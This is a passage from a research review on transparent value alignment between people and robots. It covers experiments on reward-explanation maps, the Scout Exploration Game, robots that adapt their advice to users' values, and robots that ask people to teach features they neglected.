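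| Map | Complexity, I(X;Z) | Information about reward, I(Y;Z) | Score if β = 0.1 | Score if β = 0.2 | Score if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Top and bottom rows | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Left and right halves | 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | **0.26** | −0.04 |
| Four columns | 2 | 0.59 | **0.39** | 0.19 | −0.41 |
| Eight separate squares | 3 | 0.59 | 0.29 | −0.01 | −0.91 |

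Without a map, +1 and −1 are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. In the left half, the chance of +1 is 87.5%, which leaves 0.54 bits of uncertainty, and the same is true of −1 in the right half. Dividing the grid into halves therefore provides 0.46 bits of information. Dividing it into rows is just as complex but provides no information, because both rows have the same rewards. When β, the penalty on detail, is small, the best map shows all four columns. At β = 0.2 it shows two halves, and at β = 0.5 it shows no divisions.

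Bits don't measure how large an error is, so Sanneman and colleagues judge each finished map by its *distortion*, the average squared error in the rewards that someone would predict from it. In the example, someone using the two halves would predict 0.75 on the left, which is off by 0.25 in both columns. The distortion is 0.25², or about 0.06, compared with 0.63 for a single region and zero for four columns.

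This trade-off may suit people. Sanneman and colleagues cite research showing that colour names in many languages strike a nearly ideal balance of this kind. "Crimson" is more precise than "red", but a language with a word for every shade would be hard to use.

### What people understood from the maps

Sanneman and colleagues tested the method in two online experiments. In the first, each person had to find the best path across each of two grids of 25 squares. In the *Manhattan grid*, one square was worth 1 point, and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, to a minimum of −1. In the *random grid*, every square had a random reward between −1 and 1, so neighbouring squares could have very different rewards.

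Participants saw a map with one to eight coloured regions instead of these rewards. More regions normally mean less distortion, which would make the effects of complexity and distortion hard to separate. The researchers therefore generated some maps from the true rewards and others from a square's row or column, which gave maps with the same complexity but more distortion. Each grid had 15 possible maps.

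After seeing a map, each person ranked the squares by importance (a measure of feature understanding), chose the best path (a measure of policy understanding) and answered the six NASA TLX workload questions. In the example they had seen, a square worth −1 was as important as one worth +1.

The second experiment replaced the squares with 122 colours, and people had to collect the most valuable samples on their way across a grid. The reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. In the smooth version, bluer colours were worth more. In the uneven version, two almost identical blues could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. After exclusions, each experiment had 45 participants. The correlations were:

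| | Random grid | Manhattan grid | Colours, smooth | Colours, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature understanding | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and policy understanding | −0.68 | −0.63 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood the features less well when the map was less accurate, and this held for all four reward functions. The evidence that complexity raises workload is weaker, since only one of the four correlations was significant. However, when the researchers combined the two reward functions in each experiment and allowed for differences between people, complexity had a significant effect in both. In the grids, the fitted line was:

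workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

Each extra bit, such as going from two equal regions to four, therefore added about 34 points of workload. Going from no distortion to a distortion of 0.1 lowered the average path score from about 1.02 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect path. (The line slightly overshoots the maximum.)

The ranking scores are harder to interpret. Even with no distortion, the fitted score for the grids was only 0.35 out of 1. Someone who ranked 25 different rewards at random, without ties, would average about a third under the same formula. Participants could give equal ranks to squares of the same colour, which may have lowered their scores. The correlation of −0.97 shows that people's answers closely followed the quality of the map, but it doesn't show that they understood the reward function well.

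More accurate maps didn't lead to significantly better paths in the colour experiment. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this was partly because some participants guessed the best path, even with a useless map. Participants also had to look up each sample's colour on a separate map before they could plan a path, whereas in the first experiment the rewards were drawn on the grid. Similar shades may also have been hard to tell apart.

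A designer could decide how much workload is acceptable, work out how complex an explanation can be within that limit, and then look for the most accurate explanation of that complexity. This assumes that simpler explanations always take less work to understand, but Sanneman and colleagues warn that an explanation might become harder to interpret if it is too simple. They also ask who makes the choice. Engineers might prefer detailed explanations that the people working with the robot find exhausting.

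### From grids to physical robots

A person who works with a physical robot has a harder job than the participants in these experiments. The participants had no time limit and nothing else to do, and the maps summarised a reward function that the researchers knew exactly. A robot that is still learning would also have to explain how uncertain it is and would need the person to correct it, which these experiments didn't involve.

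The colour experiment is probably the better guide to physical robots, even though its results were weaker. A designer can show on a floor plan the penalty for being near a laptop, but can't do the same for the tilt of a mug or the speed of an arm. People would have to take in these features separately and then work out what the robot will do, and better explanations didn't help with that second step.

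Behaviour explanations avoid this step, but a real robot can't safely act out its worst trajectory. Merker and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted people to compare trips that included bad ones. Running arbitrary trips on a real arm is unsafe without a filter, and a filter would leave only acceptable behaviour to show, so they used a simulation. They cite evidence that reward models fitted to filtered behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. A person who sees only acceptable trips could similarly miss a serious error in what the robot has learned. The obvious solution seems to be to show the worst trips on a screen.

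Explanations also go out of date as the robot learns. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that users may assume an update is an improvement. Each time the robot responds to a correction, the person may need to know what else has changed.

Some evidence comes from physical robots. RARE's explanations worked alongside a real arm, although they were about the rules of a game. Merker and colleagues used a real arm to compare feature explanations with trips as ways of getting better demonstrations from people. Some robots also still have reward functions simple enough to explain. *CRED* (2026), for example, learned from people's choices between pairs of trips in tabletop and navigation tasks and ran the results on physical robots. Its reward functions are weighted sums of features, so a robot with such a function could use any of the six techniques.

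### When the features aren't readable

A neural network can score camera images without using any feature that people would recognise. The robot then has no meaningful weights to display. It can still show its behaviour, but the person may not see how it relates to the reward.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) addresses this problem with TVA in mind. Its method takes part of a trip, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and shows a person both, with the average reward the network gives each. For example, a car that drives straight ahead might get 4 points, while one that swerves towards the next lane gets 2. The person can guess that the network penalises either swerving or getting close to the other lane, and more pairs could show which.

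The method scores each pair on six criteria, including how much the rewards differ, how similar the two trips are and how short they are. Wehner and colleagues tried it on a network that had learned to score rescues in a simulated burning building. They tested the pairs on a second neural network rather than on people, training it on 800 pairs and checking how well it predicted the first network's rewards for new trips. The correlation was at most 0.60, so the pairs conveyed something about the reward function but left a lot out.

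This stand-in may also differ from people in important ways. It learned from 46 hand-written features of each trip, while a person would have to notice what was relevant. Prioritizing short trips hardly helped the network, but Wehner and colleagues point out that people can consider only a few features at once, so short trips may help them much more.

Another approach is to learn a readable reward function from the start. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as computer code and an evolutionary search to look for code that explains an expert's demonstrations. The results were accurate in several simulated settings, including movement tasks and the use of Android phone apps. A programmer can read such code, test it and change a line that is wrong, which is very close to the goal of TVA. But most people who use robots aren't programmers,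 and a long program would create the same workload problem as a long list of weights.

Researchers are also looking for readable features inside the reward models used to train language models. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often tell what a feature responds to. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one of these networks into a reward model, so that a person can trace each score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) applies one to an existing reward model to find features related to safety. It then uses those features to choose which training examples to corrupt or clean up, to test whether the features affected the model.

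These reward models score text, so they don't show that the method would work for a robot's camera images. If it did, a robot could again offer a list of features and weights, and the techniques for linear reward functions would apply. But someone would have to name each feature after finding it, and the name could be wrong. If a feature labelled "near the laptop" responded to any shiny surface, a person who raised its weight to protect the laptop would also make the robot avoid the cutlery.

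## Tests of value alignment in human-robot teams

A robot in a working team is still learning what the person wants and has to finish a task while the person corrects it, unlike the robots in most experiments on reward explanations. McKinlay and colleagues conclude that researchers don't yet understand well how this continuing interaction affects alignment. Two research groups have tested parts of this interaction with people. One asked whether explanations help a person and a team of robots agree on what matters, and the other asked whether people benefit when a robot adopts their values.

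### One round of the Scout Exploration Game

Yuan and colleagues built an online game in which a person commands three simulated scouts. The scouts have to find a safe path across a 400-tile map, and they learn what a tile holds only when one of them gets close. Their other goals are to save time, investigate devices that might be bombs, explore new tiles and collect gold. These goals compete because every detour to a device or a gold bar takes time.

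Before the game, the researchers gave each person a percentage weight for each goal, with the weights adding up to 100%. Of the seven possible sets of weights, four had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except gold. The scouts didn't know which set the person had, so they started by giving each goal 25%.

In each round, the scouts look at the tiles around them and update their map. Each scout then proposes a route and, in some versions of the game, explains it. The person accepts or rejects each of the three proposals, so there are eight possible replies. The scouts use the reply to revise their estimate of the weights, then move. A scout with an accepted route follows it as far as the map allows, and a scout with a rejected route makes a new plan from the revised estimate. The scouts make only one set of proposals per round, because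 otherwise the person could keep rejecting routes until the right one came up, and would in effect be steering the scouts.

The participants could see the percentages on their screens. Reading them out would have been the quickest way to teach the scouts, but the game doesn't allow this. Yuan and colleagues argue that in real work, people's needs may be too varied to program in advance, and that people and machines may represent those needs too differently to transfer them directly. The game therefore tests what scouts can learn from someone who can judge a plan but can't state their weights, which is the situation TVA is meant for.

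The scouts look for the plan τ with the highest value of:

θ·f(τ)

Here θ is the scouts' current estimate of the four weights, and f(τ) is how much the plan should achieve on each goal, averaged over simulated versions of the unexplored map. The scouts use the same rule to choose which plans to propose. A robot designed only to learn quickly would ask about the plans it was least sure of, but Yuan and colleagues worried that such proposals would make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing the plans they rate highest also lets the scouts show the person their current estimate of the weights. If all three proposed routes ignore the suspicious devices, someone whose main goal is to find bombs can see that the scouts have misunderstood.

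### The literal update

The scouts learn from each reply in two steps. The literal update uses the noisily rational model, and assumes that people usually accept a proposal if it serves their goals better than leaving it out:

P(accept) = exp(β₁ θ·f_with) / (exp(β₁ θ·f_with) + exp(β₁ θ·f_without))

The totals f_with and f_without are what the team would achieve on each goal under plans with and without the proposal. The number β₁ measures how reliable the person's answers are.

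After the reply, the scouts move their estimate in the direction that makes this reply more probable:

θ ← θ + η·g(reply)

g(reply) = β₁ × the sum, over the proposals, of (totals the person chose − totals the scouts expected)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If necessary, the scouts then adjust the weights so that none is negative and they still add up to one.

An example with made-up numbers and only two scouts shows how this works. One scout proposes to inspect a device, and the other to fetch some gold. Each detour would gain two points on its own goal and lose two points on time. With every weight at 25%, the gains and losses cancel, so the scouts expect the person to accept each proposal half the time. With β₁ = 1 and η = 0.1, the four possible replies would lead to these estimates:

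| Reply | Time | Devices | Exploration | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| Accept the device, reject the gold | 25% | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Reject the device, accept the gold | 25% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Reject both | 45% | 15% | 25% | 15% |

If the person accepts the device and rejects the gold, the scouts raise the weight on devices to 35% and lower the weight on gold to 15%. The weight on time doesn't change, because the person accepted one detour and rejected the other.

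### The pragmatic update

The pragmatic update asks why the person sent this reply and not one of the others. It assumes that the person knows how the literal update works and tends to choose the reply that brings the scouts closest to the true weights θ*:

P(reply) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖θ + η·g(reply) − θ*‖²)

The part between the bars is the distance between the true weights and the scouts' estimate after a literal update. The number β₂ sets how strongly the person favours the most helpful reply. Choosing replies this way is a form of pedagogic action in which the person teaches through acceptances and rejections rather than demonstrations.

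Adding this assumption about the person gives the full update:

θ ← θ + η·g(reply) + 2β₂η² × (g(reply) − average g)

The average covers every reply the person could have sent, weighted by its probability. Calculating those probabilities requires θ*, which the scouts don't know, so they use the result of the literal update instead.

In the example, with β₂ = 5, the scouts assign a probability of 33% to the reply they received and 22% to each of the other three. The extra term raises the weight on devices from 35% to about 44% and lowers the weight on gold from 15% to about 6%.

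In this example, the pragmatic update only moves the scouts further in the same direction, but in other cases it can change the direction. If the scouts were almost certain that the person would accept one of the proposals, they would learn very little from the acceptance using the literal update. They would still learn from it using the pragmatic update, because the person could have taught them something else by rejecting the proposal.

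In principle, the person could reason about scouts that reason about the person, and so on without end. Yuan and colleagues stop after one level, where the scouts assume that the person considers only the literal update. This seems a realistic limit for someone playing a game.

*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced the pragmatic update and tested it with human teachers. Each participant taught a learner which squares of a small map were good, bad or neutral. At every step, they saw the learner's current estimate and ten arrows, each showing a move from one square, and chose the arrow they thought would help most. On all five maps, the pragmatic learner improved significantly more than a literal one. It learned less from people than from a computer that taught exactly as the learner assumed. With a teacher that picked arrows at random, it did no better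 than the literal learner, probably because it treated the random choices as informative.

This is a better result for pragmatic learning than the one Milli and Dragan got from people's demonstrations, where the literal robot did at least as well. A likely reason is that the teachers here could see what the learner believed, and the learner knew which ten arrows the teachers had chosen from. The scouts also know all eight replies the person could have sent. However, all the scouts in the game used both updates, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pragmatic one contributed.

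### Three kinds of explanation

To find out whether explanations help, Yuan and colleagues divided participants into three groups. The proposals-only group saw each route on the map without explanation. The brief-explanation group also saw a sentence about the route's main benefit, for example that it was among the fastest 1% the scouts had considered. In addition to this sentence, the full-explanation group saw the route's drawbacks, such as less exploration and less gold, and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

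The system also adapted its explanations to the participants. It chose among sentence templates using the satisfaction ratings they gave after each reply, and it shortened messages it had already given. Yuan and colleagues borrowed the idea of shortening repeated messages from research on how infants and apes turn repeated actions into signals. For example, a chimpanzee that often raises an arm before hitting a playmate may come to use the raised arm alone as an invitation to play.

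The participants were students at two University of California campuses who took part for course credit. Of the 167 who passed a test on the rules, 19 failed attention checks during the game. The researchers removed another 13 whose alignment scores were unusually high or low at some point, which left 135 people, 45 in each group. Removing people based on the score under study can make differences between groups look clearer than they are. These removals also affected the groups unequally, with seven from the full-explanation group, four from the proposals-only group and two from the brief-explanation group.

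The researchers measured how well the scouts had learned by comparing the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares rankings pair by pair on a scale from −1 to 1, as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs correctly, and 0.5 means 75%.

Every two rounds, participants also moved sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts were using. The scouts never received these answers, which the researchers used to measure how well people understood the scouts.

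| Group | Scouts' correlation with the true weights | People's understanding of the scouts' weights | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | About 0.2 | No improvement during the game | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | About 0.4 | Improved, and better than proposals only by the end | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | About 0.5 | Better than both other groups from halfway | 32.3 minutes |

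The scouts' estimates improved early in all three groups. Games averaged about 16 rounds, and a quarter of the way through, the scouts in both explanation groups had learned significantly more than those in the proposals-only group. They stayed ahead until the end. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

The proposals-only group provides some of the best evidence for the central claim of TVA, that people can't reliably tell from watching a robot what it has learned. These participants watched the scouts for about 20 minutes and judged more than 40 proposals, but understood the scouts' weights no better at the end than at the start.

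Even in the best group, the scouts' knowledge was far from complete, since a correlation of 0.5 means that about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. Like feature ranking, the measure ignores the size of the weights, so scouts that only slightly favoured the right goal could score as well as scouts that gave it nearly all the weight.

### Why the explanations helped

Yuan and colleagues conclude that explanations help people understand the scouts' current beliefs, so people give better replies, which help the scouts learn. The timing of the results makes this doubtful. A quarter of the way through the game, the scouts in the explanation groups were already learning better, but people's understanding of the scouts' weights did not yet differ significantly between the groups. The brief-explanation group understood the scouts better than the proposals-only group only at the end of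 the game.

The brief explanations may have helped mainly by telling people what each route was for. A line on a map doesn't show that a route is one of the fastest available. Someone who knows the route is fast can compare it with their own weights and reply sensibly, even without knowing what the scouts believe. If this is right, explaining a plan and explaining the beliefs behind it help in different ways, and the game provides good evidence only that explaining the plan improves a robot's learning.

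The full-explanation group understood the scouts' beliefs better, but this didn't make them significantly better teachers. Yuan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People may have had no attention to spare after reading three messages and studying the map. Or eight possible replies may have been too few for their better understanding to show, since a limited understanding could be enough to find the best one.

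The second reason is more encouraging for TVA. A person who sees that the scouts give gold a weight of 30% when it should be 5% can't tell them so by rejecting a route. A slider would let them, and the extra understanding might then help. In the game as tested, without one, people given full explanations took almost 50% longer than those given brief ones to play about the same number of rounds. Brief explanations seem better if the aim is only to teach the scouts, but the extra ten minutes may be worthwhile if the person also has to decide whether to leave the scouts on their own.

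### Why trust didn't change

Every five rounds, participants reported how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts were to cause harm. The three groups' answers didn't differ significantly, although their scouts had learned different amounts. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake and always reached the destination. Participants therefore had little reason to distrust even scouts that had their priorities wrong.

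In an experiment in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), people trusted a robot significantly less after it failed than when it delivered successfully. When a model adapted the robot's apologies to each person's apparent emotions, they did no better than its ordinary apologies. The scout game can't show whether explanations would protect trust after such a failure, or lower it when the scouts deserve less trust.

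The participants also had no personal stake in the weights. The researchers gave them the weights, which they could check at any time, so they never had to work out what they wanted or change their minds. People who care about the outcome might give more thoughtful replies, but they might also be less consistent. Yuan and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether better alignment improves performance on the task.

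### When the robot only gives advice

Bhat, Yang and their colleagues at the University of Michigan and elsewhere studied trust and performance more directly. Their task was very different from the scouts', so the results are hard to compare, which is a general problem in the field. In *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, a dissertation that includes the scout study, Gao (2022) notes that researchers mostly test such systems on tasks they created themselves, and calls for shared benchmarks.

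In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), each participant played a soldier searching 40 buildings for gunmen. A drone reported the chance of a threat at each building, and an intelligent agent, which the researchers also call the robot, recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle took about 15 seconds to deploy but prevented any injury. Without it, a soldier who met a gunman lost five points of health. The participant made the final decision, then rated their trust in the robot's advice on a slider.

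No one assigned the participants any weights. They knew only that they should finish quickly and protect the soldier's health, and they decided for themselves how to balance the two. The robot had its own weights for the same two goals:

reward = −w_health × (health lost) − w_time × (time lost)

The two weights add up to one, so the robot had only one number to learn about each person. In the scout game, the person's assigned weights were the standard for the whole team. In this study, neither the person's weights nor the robot's were treated as correct, so the researchers could study what happens when the robot keeps its own.

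### Learning from people who follow advice

A person may take advice because they agree with it or because they trust whoever gives it, and only the first reason reveals much about their values. The robot allows for this with the following model:

P(person follows the advice) = t + (1 − t)·q

Here t is the person's trust, between 0 and 1, and q is the probability that a noisily rational person with given weights would have made the same choice without advice. The person follows the advice out of trust with probability t, and otherwise decides for themselves.

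In this model, a robot that people trust learns mostly from their refusals. Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to care mainly about health or mainly about speed. Someone who cares mainly about health would choose the vehicle on their own 90% of the time, and someone who cares mainly about speed would choose it 30% of the time. If the robot recommends the vehicle and the person uses it, the robot's belief that they care mainly about health rises from 0.50 to 0.68 when their trust is 0.2. When their trust is 0.8, it rises only to 0.53, because a trusting person would probably have agreed anyway. If they refuse the vehicle, the belief falls to 0.13 at either level of trust, because people in the model refuse advice only when they are deciding for themselves.

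Trust also changes with experience. After each building, the model uses the person's own weights to compare the result of the robot's advice with that of the other choice. Trust rises if the advice was at least as good and falls otherwise, so the same advice can raise one person's trust and lower another's.

The researchers compared three robots:

| Robot | Learns the person's weights | Uses them to predict the person's trust and choices | Uses them to choose its advice |
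|---|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | No | No | No |
| Non-adaptive learner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adaptive learner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each participant completed three missions, one with each robot, in an order that varied between participants. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robots began with an estimate of people's weights based on earlier data from similar students, most of whom had put health before time. In the second, with 24 students, the robots began by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

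### When adapting helped

These were the average results:

| Starting estimate | Robot | Trust (0 to 1) | Advice followed (of 40) | Willingness to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | Workload (0 to 100) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Non-learner | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 36.9 | 61.5 |
| Informed | Non-adaptive learner | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 34.5 | 60.3 |
| Informed | Adaptive learner | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 39.0 | 55.8 |
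| Uninformed | Non-learner | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 38.2 | 45.9 |
| Uninformed | Non-adaptive learner | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Uninformed | Adaptive learner | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 31.1 | 51.6 |

Adapting helped a great deal when the robot started with no information. People trusted the adaptive learner more than either of the other robots, followed its advice more often and were more willing to rely on it. Workload differed significantly between the robots and was lowest with the adaptive learner. People felt less frustrated with it and thought they had performed better.

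The non-adaptive learner, by contrast, did little better than the robot that learned nothing. It had a rough estimate of what each person wanted but still based its advice on its own weights. Learning a person's values apparently does little for their trust unless the robot also acts on those values.

When the robot started with a good estimate, adapting made almost no difference, because there was little left to learn. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict. That is plausible, but the result could also be chance, since the experiment was fairly small and tested several measures.

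The adaptive learner that started with no information reached an average trust of 0.65, while the non-learner that started with a good estimate had 0.73. These figures come from two experiments with different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a designer who knows the users well could do without adaptation. A good estimate was unusually easy to get here because the participants were all students at one university. In a more varied group, a single starting estimate would probably suit fewer people, and adapting should help more.

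The uninformed robots that didn't adapt were also a weak baseline. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), they kept the same uninformed starting point, with equal weights on health and time. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot like this in a version of the task where an injury and a deployment each carried a 10-point penalty. If the chance of a threat is p, the robot loses 5 points by deploying the vehicle and an average of 5p points by not deploying it, so it never gains by deploying, however likely a threat is. A person with a weight of 0.7 on health would lose 3 points with the vehicle and an average of 7p without it, so they would want it whenever the chance of a threat was above 43%, and would soon stop trusting the robot's advice.

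The 2023 report found a similar pattern of trust with 12 participants, but these seem to be the first half of the 24 in the second experiment. The human data in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2024 book chapter, come from the same 24 people. The evidence that adapting increases trust in this task therefore comes from one small experiment. The chapter also cites a separate study of autonomous vehicles, in which continuously adapting the driving style to passengers' preferences increased trust.

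### How much is at stake

In the simulations, the effect of mismatched values depended on how dangerous the mission was. When 30% of the buildings held a threat, simulated people trusted a robot with different weights nearly as much as one that shared theirs. When 70% did, a cautious person lost most of their trust in a risk-taking robot. The adaptive robot kept people's trust at both levels of danger.

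This could partly explain why trust differed in these experiments and not in the scout game. Bad advice could get the soldier shot, while a scout with the wrong priorities would still arrive. More basically, all the scouts learned in the same way and acted on what they had learned, whereas two of Bhat's three robots ignored the person's weights when they gave advice.

Experiments with people have not yet confirmed the effect of danger, however. In the experiment with human participants, 23 of the 40 buildings held a threat, and the researchers didn't test a safer mission. The simulated people lost trust according to a formula the researchers wrote, so the simulations show what this model of trust implies, not how people would behave.

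The simulations also include a case where shared values don't lead to trust. Both the person and the robot are extremely cautious, and threats are rare. The robot recommends the vehicle almost every time, which is the right choice under the person's own weights. But most of the buildings are empty, and each time the person sees that using the vehicle wasted 15 seconds. Trust falls because the person judges the advice by what happened, rather than by the probabilities as the robot does.

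### Trust without better performance

The researchers scored each mission by adding the soldier's remaining health and the remaining time, weighted by the preferences the person had reported beforehand. On this measure, the three robots didn't differ significantly in either experiment. The University of Michigan announced in a press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), that trust and team performance improve when a robot adapts. The experiment supports this for trust and for people's impression of their own performance, but not for the mission scores.

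The researchers suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. They could see the chance of a threat and the time the vehicle would take, and they made similar choices whichever robot was advising them. The adaptive learner came to recommend what they would have done anyway. This would explain why people agreed with it more often, found the work easier and trusted it more, and why the team did no better.

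It also means that the extra trust isn't evidence of better advice. The robot had some information of its own about where threats were likely, but this could improve a decision only when the person would otherwise have chosen differently. More broadly, Bhat and colleagues question in the 2024 chapter whether a person's values are always the best ones for the team's task. They suggest that a robot might do better to adapt only partly to those values, but they haven't tested this.

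None of the three robots told people what it had learned about them, so these experiments test value alignment without transparency. The person in the overcautious pair might have been more patient with the robot if it had explained that it was putting their health first because they did.

The task was also simpler than most real decisions. It had two goals and a yes-or-no choice, and the robot assumed that people's preferences would stay the same. Someone with two minutes left and ten buildings to search might reasonably start taking more risks, and the researchers plan to allow for such changes next. The press release gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's tolerance for pain against their long-term health. If the robot learned to recommend only the exercises the patient would have chosen anyway, the patient would probably trust it more but might not recover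 any faster.

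## Explanations and questions that improve human teaching

In the scout game, people who understood more about the scouts' beliefs weren't significantly better teachers. A full account of a robot's beliefs may be less useful to a teacher than a short statement of what it hasn't learned, because the teacher can use that statement to decide what to teach next. To produce the statement, the robot has to find the gaps in its training data.

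### How a robot can find what people taught badly

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues change the noisily rational model so that each feature has its own β, which measures how carefully the person attended to that feature:

P(trip) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

Each β appears only multiplied by its weight w, so the robot can't tell whether the person isn't paying attention to the laptop (β = 0) or doesn't care about it (w = 0).

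The robot can still work out which features might have this problem. A person who is controlling a feature keeps it at a similar level on every trip, while a neglected feature varies widely. The normal amount of variation depends on the feature and the room, so the robot first simulates many demonstrators with different goals. It records how much each feature varies when a demonstrator is controlling it and when they aren't, then uses Bayes' rule to decide which case fits the real trips better.

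Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose each feature typically has a variance of 1 when people control it and 4 when they don't, and the robot starts out considering both cases equally likely. After ten trips, it might find this:

| Feature | Variance over ten trips | Probability that the person neglected it |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the mug | 1 | 5% |
| Height above the table | 2 | 63% |
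| Distance to the laptop | 3 | 98% |

The robot picks the most probable combination of neglected features, which here is height and distance to the laptop. Distance to an apple would also vary widely, but asking about it would waste the person's time, so a language model first removes the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This reduces the number of questions, but the robot would never ask about the apple, even if the person did care about it.

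The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. If the person concentrates on the laptop and the distance still varies, they probably don't mind where the mug goes.

Finally, the robot combines the old and new trips with maximum-entropy IRL, but uses each set only to learn about the features the person was attending to. Someone concentrating on the laptop may let the mug tilt, and the robot shouldn't conclude that they don't mind spills.

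In simulations, Merker and colleagues gave the robot ten trips that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five new trips. It generally recovered the reward function faster than robots that asked about randomly chosen features, even when the scene contained four irrelevant objects. There was less to gain when the neglected feature was height above the table, because controlling the other three features also happened to produce good heights.

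### Naming the gap to real teachers

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it by hand. They knew the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot's earlier training had neglected either the laptop or the person. When it asked for help, it either gave no guidance, acted out the route it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

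| Request | Change in reward | Workload (0 to 100) | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Acting out a route | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The change in reward is a fraction of the difference between the best and worst test trips, so all of these effects are small. Naming the feature was significantly better than the other two requests. The differences in workload and preference weren't significant.

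Most of the benefit seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, rather than from people giving better ones. The robot used its special weighting only when it had named a feature, because otherwise it couldn't assume what people were attending to. Without the weighting, the demonstrations people gave after the robot named a feature lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three sets, the differences were no longer significant.

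People did teach differently, though. After hearing the feature named, they overwhelmingly reported emphasising it, and they controlled the other features less tightly. After watching the robot's route, they often emphasised the wrong feature. Some people still preferred to see the route, because it gave them something concrete to correct.

Participants could also misunderstand the feature's name. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, so they moved closer to the laptop than before. Others stayed as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the behaviour as well as naming the feature.

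The robot always named the right feature in this study, and everyone had been told that the laptop and the person mattered. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method can recognise someone who is truly indifferent to a feature.

### Asking for comparisons instead

A person who neglected the laptop because the task was difficult may struggle again when the robot asks for another demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot show the person two trips and ask which is better.

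Before asking anything, the robot corrects its belief about the weights. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The researchers call the result an *informed prior*.

A robot can need fewer questions if it first discards what it believes. In the cup example, suppose careless demonstrations have left the robot 95% sure that the person doesn't care about the laptop, when they do. The robot asks them to choose between the short path over the laptop and the long one around it, and they choose the long one. This raises the probability that they care from 5% to only 15%, and it takes three such answers to pass 50%. If the robot had reset the probability to 50% before asking, one answer would have raised it to 77%.

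The informed prior also determines which questions are worth asking. The robot chooses the question whose answer should tell it most about the weights, measured in bits. Suppose it knows that tilt has a weight of 3 and length a weight of 1, but thinks the laptop's weight is equally likely to be 0 or 3. With β = 1, it could ask the person to choose between these pairs:

| Choice | Chance of the second option if the laptop's weight is 0 | Chance if it is 3 | Expected information |
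|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit of tilt, or one less | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| One more unit of time over the laptop, or one less | 50% | 95% | 0.21 bits |
| The short path over the laptop, or the long one around it | 27% | 88% | 0.30 bits |

Questions about tilt are useless because the robot already has the answer, so it doesn't need a separate rule to make it ask about the laptop.

Merker and colleagues simulated 20 combinations of neglected features in two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove. Compared with a standard method for choosing questions, the informed prior improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the earlier teaching had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. That gain came from one combination,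 so the averages are a better guide to what a designer should expect.

The researchers also ran some of the learned behaviour on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. With the informed prior, the arm kept clear of both a stove and a cat, whereas with the standard method it passed closer to whichever one the demonstrations had neglected.

A study with 12 people tested the informed prior and the explanation separately and together. In each condition, participants answered ten questions about each of two tasks. A simulated teacher had provided the robot's earlier, flawed training. In the explanation conditions, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked participants to focus on it when comparing the trips.

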